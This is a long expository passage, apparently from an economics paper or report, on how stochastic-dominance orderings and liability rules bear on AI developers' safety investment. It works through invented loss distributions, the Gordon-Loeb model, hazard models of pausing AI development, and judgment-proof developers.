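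B and C also illustrate a theorem from *Stochastic Ordering under Weaker Likelihood-Ratio Shape Conditions* (Derbazi, 2026). If the probability ratio rises to a single peak and then falls, the hazard-rate order and first-order dominance are equivalent, and both hold exactly when the ratio starts at 1 or more. B's ratio to C has this shape and starts at 1, so both hold. E's ratio to A also has this shape but starts at 0.98, so neither holds. C's ratio to A dips and then climbs, so the theorem does not apply, and C can dominate A without satisfying the hazard-rate order.

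**The hazard rate ordering implies first-order dominance.** The exceedance ratio is 1 at any threshold below zero. If it never rises as the threshold increases, it is at most 1 everywhere, which is first-order dominance. Comparing C with A shows that first-order dominance does not imply the hazard rate ordering.

**From first-order dominance to the increasing convex order.** The expected loss above *t* is the area under the exceedance curve to the right of *t*. Lowering the curve without raising it anywhere cannot increase this area, so first-order dominance implies the increasing convex order. Comparing E with A shows that the converse fails. The implication requires a finite mean, as *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) points out. The Pareto losses discussed earlier have no finite mean, so the increasing convex order cannot distinguish their two levels of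 effort.

**From the increasing convex order to the mean.** Setting *t* to zero gives the expected loss, so the increasing convex order implies the ordering by means. The converse fails, though the table has no counterexample because the two orderings rank its five distributions the same way. Suppose that safety work on A eliminated the two smaller losses but raised the chance of the $1,000 billion loss from 0.005 to 0.0052. The expected loss would fall from $5.32 billion to $5.20 billion, while the expected loss above $10 billion would rise from $4.95 billion to $5.15 billion.

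### Second-order dominance and mean-preserving spreads

Economists more often meet the increasing convex order as second-order stochastic dominance, which compares gains. One gain dominates another if everyone with an increasing, concave utility function likes it at least as much. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, note that second-order dominance becomes the increasing convex order when the variables are treated as losses. The change of sign turns the concave functions into convex ones. A modeller who kept the concave functions when applying the condition to losses would be describing people who mind each additional billion lost less than the last.

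Guan and colleagues also prove that a loss is worse in the increasing convex order exactly when it has the same distribution as the better loss plus an extra amount that meets one condition. The extra amount can be negative in some cases, but its average must be zero or more across the cases where the better loss is at or above a given level, whatever level is chosen. A's loss has the same distribution as E's plus such an amount. If one random draw generates both losses, A's loss is $990 billion larger than E's in 0.3 percent of draws, $9 billion larger in 1 percent and $1 billion smaller in 2 percent. The last group, where E's safeguard causes a loss that A avoids, prevents first-order dominance.

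When two distributions have the same mean, the comparison is purely about spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered four answers to the question of when Y is more variable than X:

- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever the value of X.
- Every risk-averse person prefers X.
- Y has more weight in its tails.
- Y has a greater variance.

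They proved that the first three lead to the same ordering and the fourth does not.

Their third answer uses the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the mean. In the discrete version, the probabilities of four outcomes change. A spread applied to A could move a probability of 0.0198 from the $1 billion loss to no loss, and 0.00002 from the $10 billion loss to the $1,000 billion loss. The first move lowers the expected loss by $0.0198 billion and the second raises it by the same amount. Accidents become about a fifth less frequent, but no risk-averse person who bears the whole loss is better off.

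Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) define a simpler spread with three outcomes, in which probability moves from one outcome to a smaller and a larger one. Starting from the $10 billion loss, 110 times as much probability would have to move down to $1 billion as up to $1,000 billion to keep the mean unchanged. They show that two three-point spreads can produce any four-point spread, and they use their definition to correct a mistake in the 1970 proof. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, directly constructs a sequence of mean-preserving spreads from one simple lottery to another when the first dominates the other in second order and their means are equal.

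Variance can rank any two distributions with the same mean, but Rothschild and Stiglitz show that some risk-averse people will prefer the one with the higher variance. They also show that only people with quadratic utility always agree with the variance ranking.

The orderings above treat harm as a single number. With two or more kinds of harm, such as deaths and property damage, testing every weighted sum of them is not enough. Guéant shows that even if every weighted sum is less spread out under one distribution than under another, some convex function of the harms taken together can still have a higher average under the first.

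### Which conclusion needs which order

Some conclusions about safety effort depend only on how it changes the mean loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Training on more safety data makes accidents less probable, and each firm's costs rise in proportion to the number of accidents. The paper covers everyday failures such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Only average costs enter the firms' profits, so the finding that the supplier may invest too little in safety does not depend on how effort changes the rest of the distribution.

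Ge and Zhu need a stronger ordering because the company in their liability insurance model may be risk-averse and bears part of each loss. They assume only first-order dominance. The table gives the weakest of these orders that guarantees each conclusion about gross losses.

| Conclusion about higher effort | Order needed | Invented distributions that satisfy the order against A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm is no higher | Comparison of means | B, C, E |
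| Nobody who is risk-averse and bears the whole loss is worse off, and insurance above any threshold has no higher pure premium | Increasing convex | B, C, E |
| No loss threshold is more likely to be passed, and no capped payment has a higher average | First-order dominance | B, C |
| Losses that pass any given threshold are no worse than before | Hazard-rate | B |
| A smaller loss is never weaker evidence of high effort than a larger one | Likelihood-ratio | B |

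The likelihood-ratio order implies everything else in the table, so assuming it at the start can settle the question the model was meant to answer. Suppose the question is whether emergency services should prepare for costlier accidents as developers spend more on safety. Under the likelihood-ratio order, or even the hazard-rate order, the average cost of an accident cannot rise, so the answer is no whatever else the model contains, whereas with C it would be yes.

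A modeller can also make the assumption unknowingly by choosing a particular family of distributions. Dümbgen and Mösching compare two distributions, one with mean 1 and variance 1 and the other with mean 3 and variance 6. The two satisfy the likelihood-ratio order if both are gamma distributions, a common choice for insurance losses, but not if both are normal. By a result in Shaked and Shanthikumar, the two normal distributions do not satisfy first-order dominance either.

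For the exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma, the probability of a loss above *x* is e^(−x/m), where *m* is the mean. In an invented example separate from A to E, effort halves the mean loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. The chance of a loss above $10 billion then falls from 37 percent to 14 percent, but the chance of a loss above $100 billion falls by a factor of about 22,000. The choice of distribution implies this much larger reduction in catastrophic risk, even if the modeller has evidence only about the average.

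## How models let effort change accident frequency and severity

Modellers rarely specify F(x|a) separately for each loss x. They usually choose a simpler form, such as an accident probability that falls as spending rises. This choice determines the rest of the distribution and often whether first-order dominance holds.

### Frequency effort and severity effort

Economists distinguish self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A burglar alarm is an example of the first and a fire extinguisher of the second. The distinction goes back to Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, calls both prevention. Plainer names are frequency effort for self-protection and severity effort for self-insurance.

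An AI developer can reduce the frequency of accidents by finding flaws through testing before release. It can reduce their severity by limiting how much money an AI agent can move without human approval, since the agent can still make a mistake but it will cost less.

*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) recounts Ehrlich and Becker's finding that insurance is a substitute for effort to reduce the severity of accidents but can be a complement to effort to reduce their frequency. A firm has less reason to shrink a loss that its insurer will pay for, but it may have more reason to prevent accidents if doing so lowers its premium. Limits on liability also affect the two kinds of effort differently.

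### Accident probability times severity

Suppose that at most one accident happens in a period. It has probability p(a), and G(x|a) is the probability that an accident costs at most *x*. Every accident causes some loss. For any *x* of zero or more,

P(L > x | a) = p(a) × [1 − G(x|a)].

If more effort lowers p and doesn't raise 1 − G at any *x*, the product p(1 − G) cannot rise at any *x*, so high effort dominates. The same is true if p stays the same and accidents become less severe.

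If p and severity move in opposite directions, the result depends on the numbers. The table splits each of the five invented distributions into p and severity.

| Invented distribution | Chance of an accident | Accidents above $1 billion | Accidents above $10 billion | Average accident ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low effort) | 0.10 | 30% | 5% | 53.2 |
| B | 0.05 | 30% | 5% | 53.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 40% | 9% | 93.7 |
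| D | 0.04 | 37.5% | 17.5% | 177.6 |
| E | 0.12 | 16.7% | 1.7% | 19.0 |

In B, effort changes only how often accidents happen. In C and D, accidents become rarer but worse. C still dominates A because the number of accidents halves while the share that are catastrophes rises by a factor of only 1.8. D does not dominate A, because the number of accidents falls by a factor of 2.5 but the catastrophic share rises by a factor of 3.5. In general, effort that makes accidents rarer but worse still achieves dominance if, for every loss size, the probability that an accident exceeds that size rises by no more than the factor by which accidents become rarer.

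By contrast, dominance always fails for E, where accidents become more frequent but milder. At *x* = 0 the formula reduces to p(a), because every accident causes a loss greater than zero. Any rise in frequency therefore breaks dominance, however mild the accidents become.

This depends on what counts as an accident. If a regulator records only losses above $1 billion, the recorded frequency is 0.03 under A and 0.02 under E, and the share of recorded accidents that are catastrophes is 17 percent under A and 10 percent under E. On that record E dominates A, and its safeguard appears to reduce both frequency and severity.

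If effort enters a model only through the accident probability p(a), more effort lowers the probability of every positive loss in the same proportion. The loss distributions then satisfy the likelihood-ratio order, which is stronger than first-order dominance. This makes frequency-only effort convenient to model, but it also rules out C, D and E by assumption.

### Heavy-tailed severities

If severity follows a Pareto distribution with minimum loss m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α for x ≥ m. The minimum sets the scale of the losses, and the tail index α determines how fast the probability falls as x grows. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

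In an invented example separate from A to E, low effort gives an accident probability of 0.10, a minimum loss of $1 billion and a tail index of 1. Each of the other rows changes one of these values.

| Invented Pareto case | Chance of a loss above $10 billion | Above $100 billion | Above $1,000 billion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| Accident probability halved | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | Infinite |
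| Minimum loss halved | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | Infinite |
| Tail index raised to 1.5 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.0000032 | $0.3 billion |

All three changes produce dominance. Halving the scale has the same effect on large losses as halving the frequency, and the two differ only for losses below $1 billion. An analyst whose records start at $1 billion therefore could not tell whether the safety work had prevented half of the accidents or made each one half as large.

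Halving the number of accidents and halving their size reduce the chance of a large loss equally only when α is 1. Halving the size of every accident multiplies that chance by 0.5^α, which is a 75 percent reduction if α is 2 but only a 29 percent reduction if α is 0.5. With α at 0.5, accidents would have to shrink to a quarter of their size to halve the chance of a large loss. The heavier the tail, the less a developer gains by shrinking accidents compared with preventing them.

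Raising the tail index, by contrast, reduces the chance of larger losses by a larger factor. In the example, it cuts the chance of a loss above $10 billion by a factor of about 3 and above $1,000 billion by a factor of about 32. It also makes the expected loss finite, which no change in frequency or scale can do.

Conversely, if effort makes the tail even slightly heavier, it raises the chance of a sufficiently large loss, no matter how much rarer accidents become. Suppose the minimum loss is $1 billion, and effort cuts the accident probability from 0.10 to 0.01 but lowers the tail index from 1.5 to 1. The exceedance curves cross at $100 billion, and high effort makes losses above that size more likely. If the index falls only to 1.4, the curves cross at ten billion billion dollars. No actual loss could be that large, so this second failure of dominance doesn't matter in practice. With heavy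 tails, it is therefore worth calculating where the curves cross before treating the crossing as a problem.

### Spending on security

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-studied information security model of effort that makes breaches less frequent. A firm holds data that attackers may steal. With no further spending, a breach has probability *v* and costs a fixed amount *X*. Spending an amount *a* lowers the probability to p(a). As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains, the firm should spend until another dollar reduces expected loss by only a dollar.

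Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, lists the conditions on p(a). Extra spending always lowers the probability, but by less and less, and enough spending brings it as close to zero as one likes. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions that meet these conditions:

- p(a) = v / (ra + 1)^β
- p(a) = v^(ra + 1)

Here *r* measures how productive the spending is. The first function is a power function, and the second is an exponential in which each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk.

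Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best level of spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss with no spending. In an invented example, a breach would cost $10 billion and has probability 0.5 with no spending, and *r* is 1 per billion dollars in the exponential form. The best level of spending is then $1.79 billion, which is 36 percent of the $5 billion expected loss and lowers the probability of a breach to 0.14.

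Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the bound to every function that is log-convex, meaning that no dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Let E be the expected loss before any spending and R the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, a\*. There, one more dollar saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so

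R ≤ E × e^(−a\*/R).

Multiplying both sides by a\*/R gives

a\* ≤ E × (a\*/R) × e^(−a\*/R).

The expression y × e^(−y) is never greater than 1/e, so a\* is at most E/e.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If protections work independently, their effects multiply, so two filters that each miss a tenth of attacks together miss a hundredth. A firm that buys the most cost-effective protections first will then remove a smaller proportion of the remaining risk with each additional dollar. But some protections are useful only together. If thieves can copy an AI model by either of two routes, closing one may achieve little until the developer closes the other. The second purchase then removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the first, and the proof fails.

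Gordon and Loeb had left open whether 37 percent was the limit for every function that met their conditions. Kjell Hausken found functions that exceeded it, but they broke some of the conditions. Willemson then found one that met them all. It starts from a case where a finite amount of spending, *s*, removes the risk completely:

p(a) = v × (1 − a/s)^q for *a* below *s*, and zero above it.

Optimal spending can reach ((q − 1)/q)^(q − 1) of the expected loss, which is 44 percent when *q* is 3 and approaches 50 percent as *q* falls towards 2. Strictly, the conditions do not allow the risk to reach zero, but Willemson showed that one can change the function beyond the optimal level of spending without affecting the result. If the second derivative need not be continuous, *q* can fall towards 1 and the maximum approaches 100 percent. The curve is then nearly a straight line, and a firm that can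 remove a risk at a constant price per unit will pay up to almost the whole expected loss to do so.

The bound also assumes that attackers' behaviour is fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker also choose how much to invest, and finds that a defender may reasonably spend up to the full potential loss. This matters more for AI misuse, where people look for ways around safeguards, than for accidents. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes the original model's assumption that the threat is constant.

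The choice of function affects how the best amount to spend depends on the initial probability of a breach. In the exponential example above, suppose that probability is 0.99 instead of 0.5. The first dollar of spending then reduces the expected loss by only about 10 cents, so the firm should spend nothing, even though it expects to lose $9.9 billion. Lelarge shows that, throughout the exponential family, spending does little for a system that is very likely to fail. In the power family, the best amount to spend rises with the initial probability. Willemson remarks that there is no reason to assume that either family describes a real situation.

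In all these models, dominance follows from assuming that spending lowers the probability of a breach and that every breach costs the same. The 37 percent bound, however, depends on how quickly that probability falls.

### Safety-training data

Tsoy applies a power function to AI. A firm's cost per unit of output when it uses a language model is

c = c₀ + b / n^β,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *b* is the size of the avoidable accident costs and β measures how easily the model learns to be safe. The constant c₀ includes production costs and the cost of accidents that would remain with perfect training. The second term has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's power family, as Tsoy points out, but the justification is different. It comes from learning theory and from neural scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's errors fall as its training data grow.

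Tsoy does not estimate β. If β were 0.5, halving the avoidable accident costs would take four times as much data, and cutting them to a tenth would take a hundred times as much.

The firm chooses the amount of data, *n*, by weighing accident costs against the price of data, and the best amount is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)). With β at 0.5, doubling the accident penalty, b, would lead the firm to use 59 percent more data, which would make avoidable accidents only about 21 percent less frequent.

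The firm and the model's supplier both contribute data to *n*. The supplier's data count for less than data from the firm's own business, so *n* is the firm's amount plus the supplier's amount raised to a power between 0 and 1. When the supplier collects more, the firm collects less, but the total never falls.

Tsoy assumes that more data make accidents rarer. Dominance follows if the loss from each accident also stays the same or falls, but Tsoy's model has no severity distribution. Scaling laws help little here, because an AI model's average error can fall while its rare errors become worse.

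An extension gives each safety property, such as avoiding toxic output or unqualified advice, its own data and its own power function, so effort becomes a set of numbers, one for each property. If a developer increases its total budget but moves data away from one property, accidents involving that property become more frequent, and dominance can fail if those accidents cause the largest losses.

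### Safety knowledge and hazard over time

Several economic models from late 2026 ask whether slowing AI development would make it safer. Their measure of danger is the hazard over time, the instantaneous rate at which a catastrophe may occur if it has not occurred already. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it is

hazard = [h + k × (speed of capability growth)] × e^(−S).

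The first term, *h*, is state hazard, the danger per month of keeping a model of a given capability in use. The second is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both *h* and *k* vary with capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's scenario runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so H is −ln(0.25), or 1.39.

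Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the start and continues its usual safety research during the pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the knowledge gained in such a year at 1.03 units, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 39 percent. Hazard during the pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, which brings the probability to 40 percent.

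The 75 percent and the 40 percent are both inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. The calculation therefore shows how productive safety research would have to be for both judgments to be right. Gan says that the numbers are not estimates and that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed probability were still 75 percent, the knowledge gained in the year would lower the probability only to about 56 percent, before counting the hazard during the pause. The 75 percent is also disputed, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

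The same knowledge reduces the probability of catastrophe by a larger proportion when the initial risk is smaller. Multiplying the hazard by 0.36 cuts a 75 percent probability roughly in half, but it cuts a 10 percent probability to less than 4 percent. This is because a developer that avoids one catastrophe at high hazard is likely to face another later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research. The policy lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in another, and in both the cumulative hazard falls by a little under half.

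Gan's exponential form makes very low risks much easier to reach than Tsoy's power function does. In Tsoy's function with β at 0.5, reducing avoidable accidents by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as much data. In Gan's scenario, reducing the hazard by the same factor takes 4.6 units of knowledge, or about four and a half years of safety research at the usual rate. Gan's figure assumes that knowledge gained from today's models protects just as well against much stronger ones, and Gan notes that the results depend on how well that knowledge carries over.

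Extra computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Safety research normally gets 5 percent of the developer's computing power. Giving it all of that power would make knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share safety research gets.

The 37 percent bound does not hold in this model, even if knowledge grows in proportion to spending. The hazard then falls exponentially, but the probability of catastrophe does not. While the cumulative hazard is above 1 (a probability above 63 percent), each unit of knowledge lowers the probability by more than the last. If a catastrophe caused a fixed loss and had an initial probability of 75 percent, optimal spending could reach about 45 percent of the expected loss. At 10 percent, the limit would be only slightly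 above 37 percent. A related difficulty arises in models with risk-averse people. Peter (2025) warns in *The Self-Protection Problem* that even with only two outcomes, the benefit of frequency effort minus its cost need not have a single peak, so a point where marginal benefit equals marginal cost may not be the best choice.

Whether more effort gives dominance in Gan's model depends on the kind of effort. If the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, capabilities arrive on the same dates but with more safety knowledge in place. This lowers the hazard throughout, and therefore the probability of catastrophe. Because the model has only two outcomes, a lower probability of catastrophe is enough for dominance. The result assumes that knowledge reduces every hazard and never adds one.

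Effort that takes the form of delay does not automatically produce dominance, because going more slowly leaves the total step hazard unchanged but adds months of state hazard. At full speed, step and state hazard each contribute half of the total H of 1.39. If a developer took twice as long over every stage but learned nothing extra, state hazard would double, raising H to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent. The developer would break even only if extra knowledge cut the hazard at every stage by a third.

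The risk added by a delay also depends on when it happens. A year-long pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard because the first model is not very dangerous. By the end of the full-speed period, state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a pause there would add the same amount in about a day.

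## How much effort a developer chooses under liability

Effort costs money, so somebody has to decide how much of it is worthwhile. For society as a whole, the best level of effort *a* minimises

c(a) + E[L | a],

where c(a) is the cost of the effort and E[L | a] is the expected loss. The developer minimises c(a) plus whatever it expects to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. If it also had unlimited assets, its problem would be identical to society's. Real developers have limited assets, and this changes how much effort they make and sometimes what kind.

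### What society would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out the social side for one loss, human extinction. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety spending for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. At the best level of spending,

share of income spent on safety / share consumed = elasticity × probability of extinction × value of life.

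The elasticity is the percentage by which the probability of extinction falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption per person. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a 1 percent probability of extinction, society should spend 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent, of its income on safety.

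The elasticity depends on how much people already spend, so Jones also specifies a full curve of risk against spending. The curve is exponential, like one of Gordon and Loeb's functions, but spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If only people alive now count, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Giving modest weight to one future generation raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

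These results depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and hard to reduce. For example, it is best if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and everything else stays at its main value.

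Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main case, where AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the planner is fairly averse to risk, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, which rises without limit as consumption grows, the planner would accept up to 45 percent. Even that planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of annual consumption to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

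The 87.5 percent is the most the planner would pay for complete safety if it were available. Jones's 15.8 percent is the best amount to spend on safety work that only partly succeeds, so the two figures measure different things.

Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk of 0.28 percent also depends on the level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. They set this level to 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 on the same scale. If they had set the level to 100, their formula would put the acceptable risk at about 6 percent.

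### A cap on what the developer pays

In both papers a planner chooses on everyone's behalf. A developer chooses for itself, and the most it can pay is what it owns. Suppose that it has assets *W*, and that spending on safety does not reduce them. It pays the smaller of *L* and *W*. The expected loss was the whole area under the exceedance curve, and the expected payment is the part of that area between zero and *W*:

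expected payment = ∫₀^W P(L > x | a) dx.

Raising *W* slightly adds a thin strip to this area. The height of the strip is P(L > W | a), the probability that the loss exceeds *W*, so this is the derivative of the expected payment with respect to *W*. A developer with one more dollar of assets pays that dollar only when the loss is greater than *W*.

Before subtracting the extra cost, a developer's gain from choosing high effort over low effort is the area between the two exceedance curves from zero to *W*. Under first-order dominance the high-effort curve is never above the low-effort curve, so this area cannot shrink as *W* grows. The extra cost of high effort does not depend on *W*. A developer that finds high effort worthwhile at one level of assets therefore finds it worthwhile at any higher level. Since this holds for every pair of effort levels, raising *W* never lowers effort, except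 possibly when the developer is indifferent between two levels.

The argument works for any cost function. Safety work may become cheaper or more expensive as the developer does more of it, or it may come only in large, indivisible projects. The argument also doesn't require effort to have diminishing returns, which dominance does not guarantee.

Society faces the same problem as a developer with no cap on its liability. So under dominance, a developer with limited assets never chooses more effort than is best for society, apart from ties.

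Without dominance, raising the cap on what a developer pays can lower its effort. If high effort makes losses above $10 billion more likely, a developer gains less from it as its assets grow beyond $10 billion, because it has to pay more of those losses. A developer that was only just willing to pay for high effort will then no longer choose it.

### A developer with $50 billion

Suppose the developer in the invented example has assets of $50 billion. It would pay for the two smaller losses in full but only 5 percent of the $1,000 billion loss. The gains in the table do not subtract the cost of effort.

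| Invented distribution | Developer's expected payment ($ billion) | Developer's gain over A | Society's gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (low effort) | 0.57 | | |
| B | 0.285 | 0.285 | 2.66 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.635 |
| D | 0.455 | 0.115 | −1.785 |
| E | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.04 |

Moving from A to B is worth $0.285 billion to the developer and $2.66 billion to society. If the safety work cost $0.5 billion, society would benefit overall, but the developer would refuse to pay for it. A developer would need assets of at least $136 billion to find the work worthwhile at that cost.

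Moving from A to D gains the developer $115 million and costs society $1.785 billion. The developer saves $215 million from having fewer small accidents. The chance of the $1,000 billion loss rises by 0.002, but the developer would pay only $50 billion of that loss, so its expected cost rises by $100 million. It would therefore spend up to $115 million on safety work that leaves society worse off.

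Under dominance, private and social interests therefore differ only in strength, but when the distributions cross, they can conflict. For B and C, the developer gains from the effort but less than society does, so a regulator who pushes for more of the same effort helps society, whereas for D the regulator would do harm.

The developer's gain from D also rises and then falls with its assets. The gain is $0.06 billion for a developer with $1 billion in assets and peaks at $0.195 billion for one with $10 billion. For a developer with assets above $107.5 billion, the gain is negative, and the developer would refuse D even if it were free. If D cost $0.15 billion, a developer with $10 billion would choose it and one with $50 billion would not. In that case a higher cap reduces effort, which benefits the public.

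### Judgment-proof injurers

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents caused by such parties and shows that they take too little care under strict liability, because they do not bear the whole loss. In the model, care lowers the probability of an accident but not its size, and the cost of care does not reduce the party's assets. Effort that only lowers the probability of an accident always produces dominance, so Shavell's result is a special case of the one above.

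Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, assumed instead that the injurer pays for care out of the same assets that would go to victims. Under this assumption, the injurer may take too little care or too much, and a richer injurer does not necessarily take more.

A developer that can't pay for all the harm from an accident can spend too much on care, because part of that spending comes out of the money victims would receive. Suppose that an accident would cost $10 billion and the developer has $10 billion. Spending $1 billion on safety leaves a 40 percent chance of an accident, and spending $2 billion leaves a 31 percent chance. The expected cost to society, including the safety spending, is $5 billion with the lower spending and $5.1 billion with the higher, so the lower spending is better. In an accident the developer loses whatever it has left, which is $9 billion after the lower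 spending and $8 billion after the higher. Its own expected costs are therefore $4.6 billion with the lower spending and $4.48 billion with the higher, so it chooses the higher. A developer with $12 billion could pay in full in either case and would choose the lower.

The earlier result about caps does not apply here, because the developer now pays the smaller of L + c(a) and its assets, *W*. As with A and B, the distributions of loss plus safety cost generally cross even when the gross losses satisfy dominance, so a developer with more assets can take less care.

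The effect is tiny for rare catastrophes, because the victims bear a dollar of safety spending only if the developer goes bankrupt. Under A, a developer with $50 billion goes bankrupt with a probability of 0.005, so a dollar of safety work costs it 99.5 cents on average. Excessive care is a more realistic concern for a small firm that is quite likely to fail than for a large one facing an improbable disaster.

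### Four precaution technologies

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, extended the analysis to effort that changes the size of accidents. They studied four cases: frequency effort, severity effort, a single measure that affects both frequency and severity, and a separate measure for each. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, then added Beard's assumption to all four cases. The table gives their results for injurers whose assets may be too small to cover the harm they cause.

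| What effort changes | Safety spending does not reduce assets | Safety spending reduces assets |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | Too little | Too little, the right amount or too much |
| Severity only | None or the right amount | None or the right amount |
| Both, through one measure | Too little or the right amount | Too much is possible if, at the social optimum, another dollar of care reduces the harm by less than a dollar |
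| Each, through its own measure | The right amount of both, or no severity effort and too little, enough or too much frequency effort | The same, but total spending may also exceed the social optimum |

In all eight cases, excessive care arises only for effort that lowers the probability of an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest illustrate how changes in probability differ from changes in the size of the harm, using an injurer who has assets of 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 120. The expected harm is 12 and the expected payment is 10. If carelessness doubles the probability, the expected harm rises to 24 and the expected payment to 20, so the injurer bears most of the increase. If carelessness doubles the size of the harm instead, the expected harm again rises to 24, but the expected payment stays at 10.

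Severity effort therefore saves a developer nothing unless it brings the loss below the developer's assets. Under A, halving the largest loss from $1,000 billion to $500 billion would save society $2.5 billion on average. A developer with $50 billion in assets would save nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way.

A developer may skip a worthwhile precaution even if it has enough money to pay for the smaller accident that the precaution would leave. In an invented example separate from A to E, an accident has a probability of 0.10 and costs $100 billion, but a $3 billion containment system would reduce that cost to $20 billion. The system cuts society's expected total cost from $10 billion to $5 billion. A developer with $40 billion can pay at most that amount, so it expects to pay $4 billion without the system. With the system, it expects to pay $5 billion, made up of $3 billion for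 containment and $2 billion for accidents, so it does not install it. Only a developer with at least $50 billion would.

Suppose the developer can also spend $1 billion on testing that lowers the accident probability to 0.06. Containment alone is still best for society, with an expected cost of $5 billion, compared with $7 billion for testing alone and $5.2 billion for both. The developer prefers testing alone, which has an expected cost to it of $1 billion plus 6 percent of its $40 billion in assets, or $3.4 billion. It therefore does more testing than is best for society and no containment. It would choose containment alone only if its assets were at least about $67 billion.

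Dari Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect, and it does not depend on Beard's assumption. It also shows why it matters whether effort is treated as a single number. Testing and containment each produce a loss distribution that dominates the one with no effort, but the two distributions cross because testing makes accidents rarer and containment makes them smaller. A developer with limited assets can choose the wrong measure even though both improve safety.

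### Are frontier AI developers judgment-proof?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that frontier AI developers are partly judgment-proof, because insolvency limits what they can pay, whatever the law requires. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that this was not the industry's main problem, and disagreed with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who had also treated it as the main problem.

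In the later paper, Trout asked whether a developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many smaller companies probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their assets were mostly staff and intellectual property. After a disaster, their investors might supply more money or rush to sell. These figures date from mid-2025, before Anthropic filed for its stock market listing.

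Trout also objected that the standard model ignores future profits and whatever else the people in charge would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and considered the race for market share at least as important. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, still recommends compulsory insurance, though mainly for other reasons.

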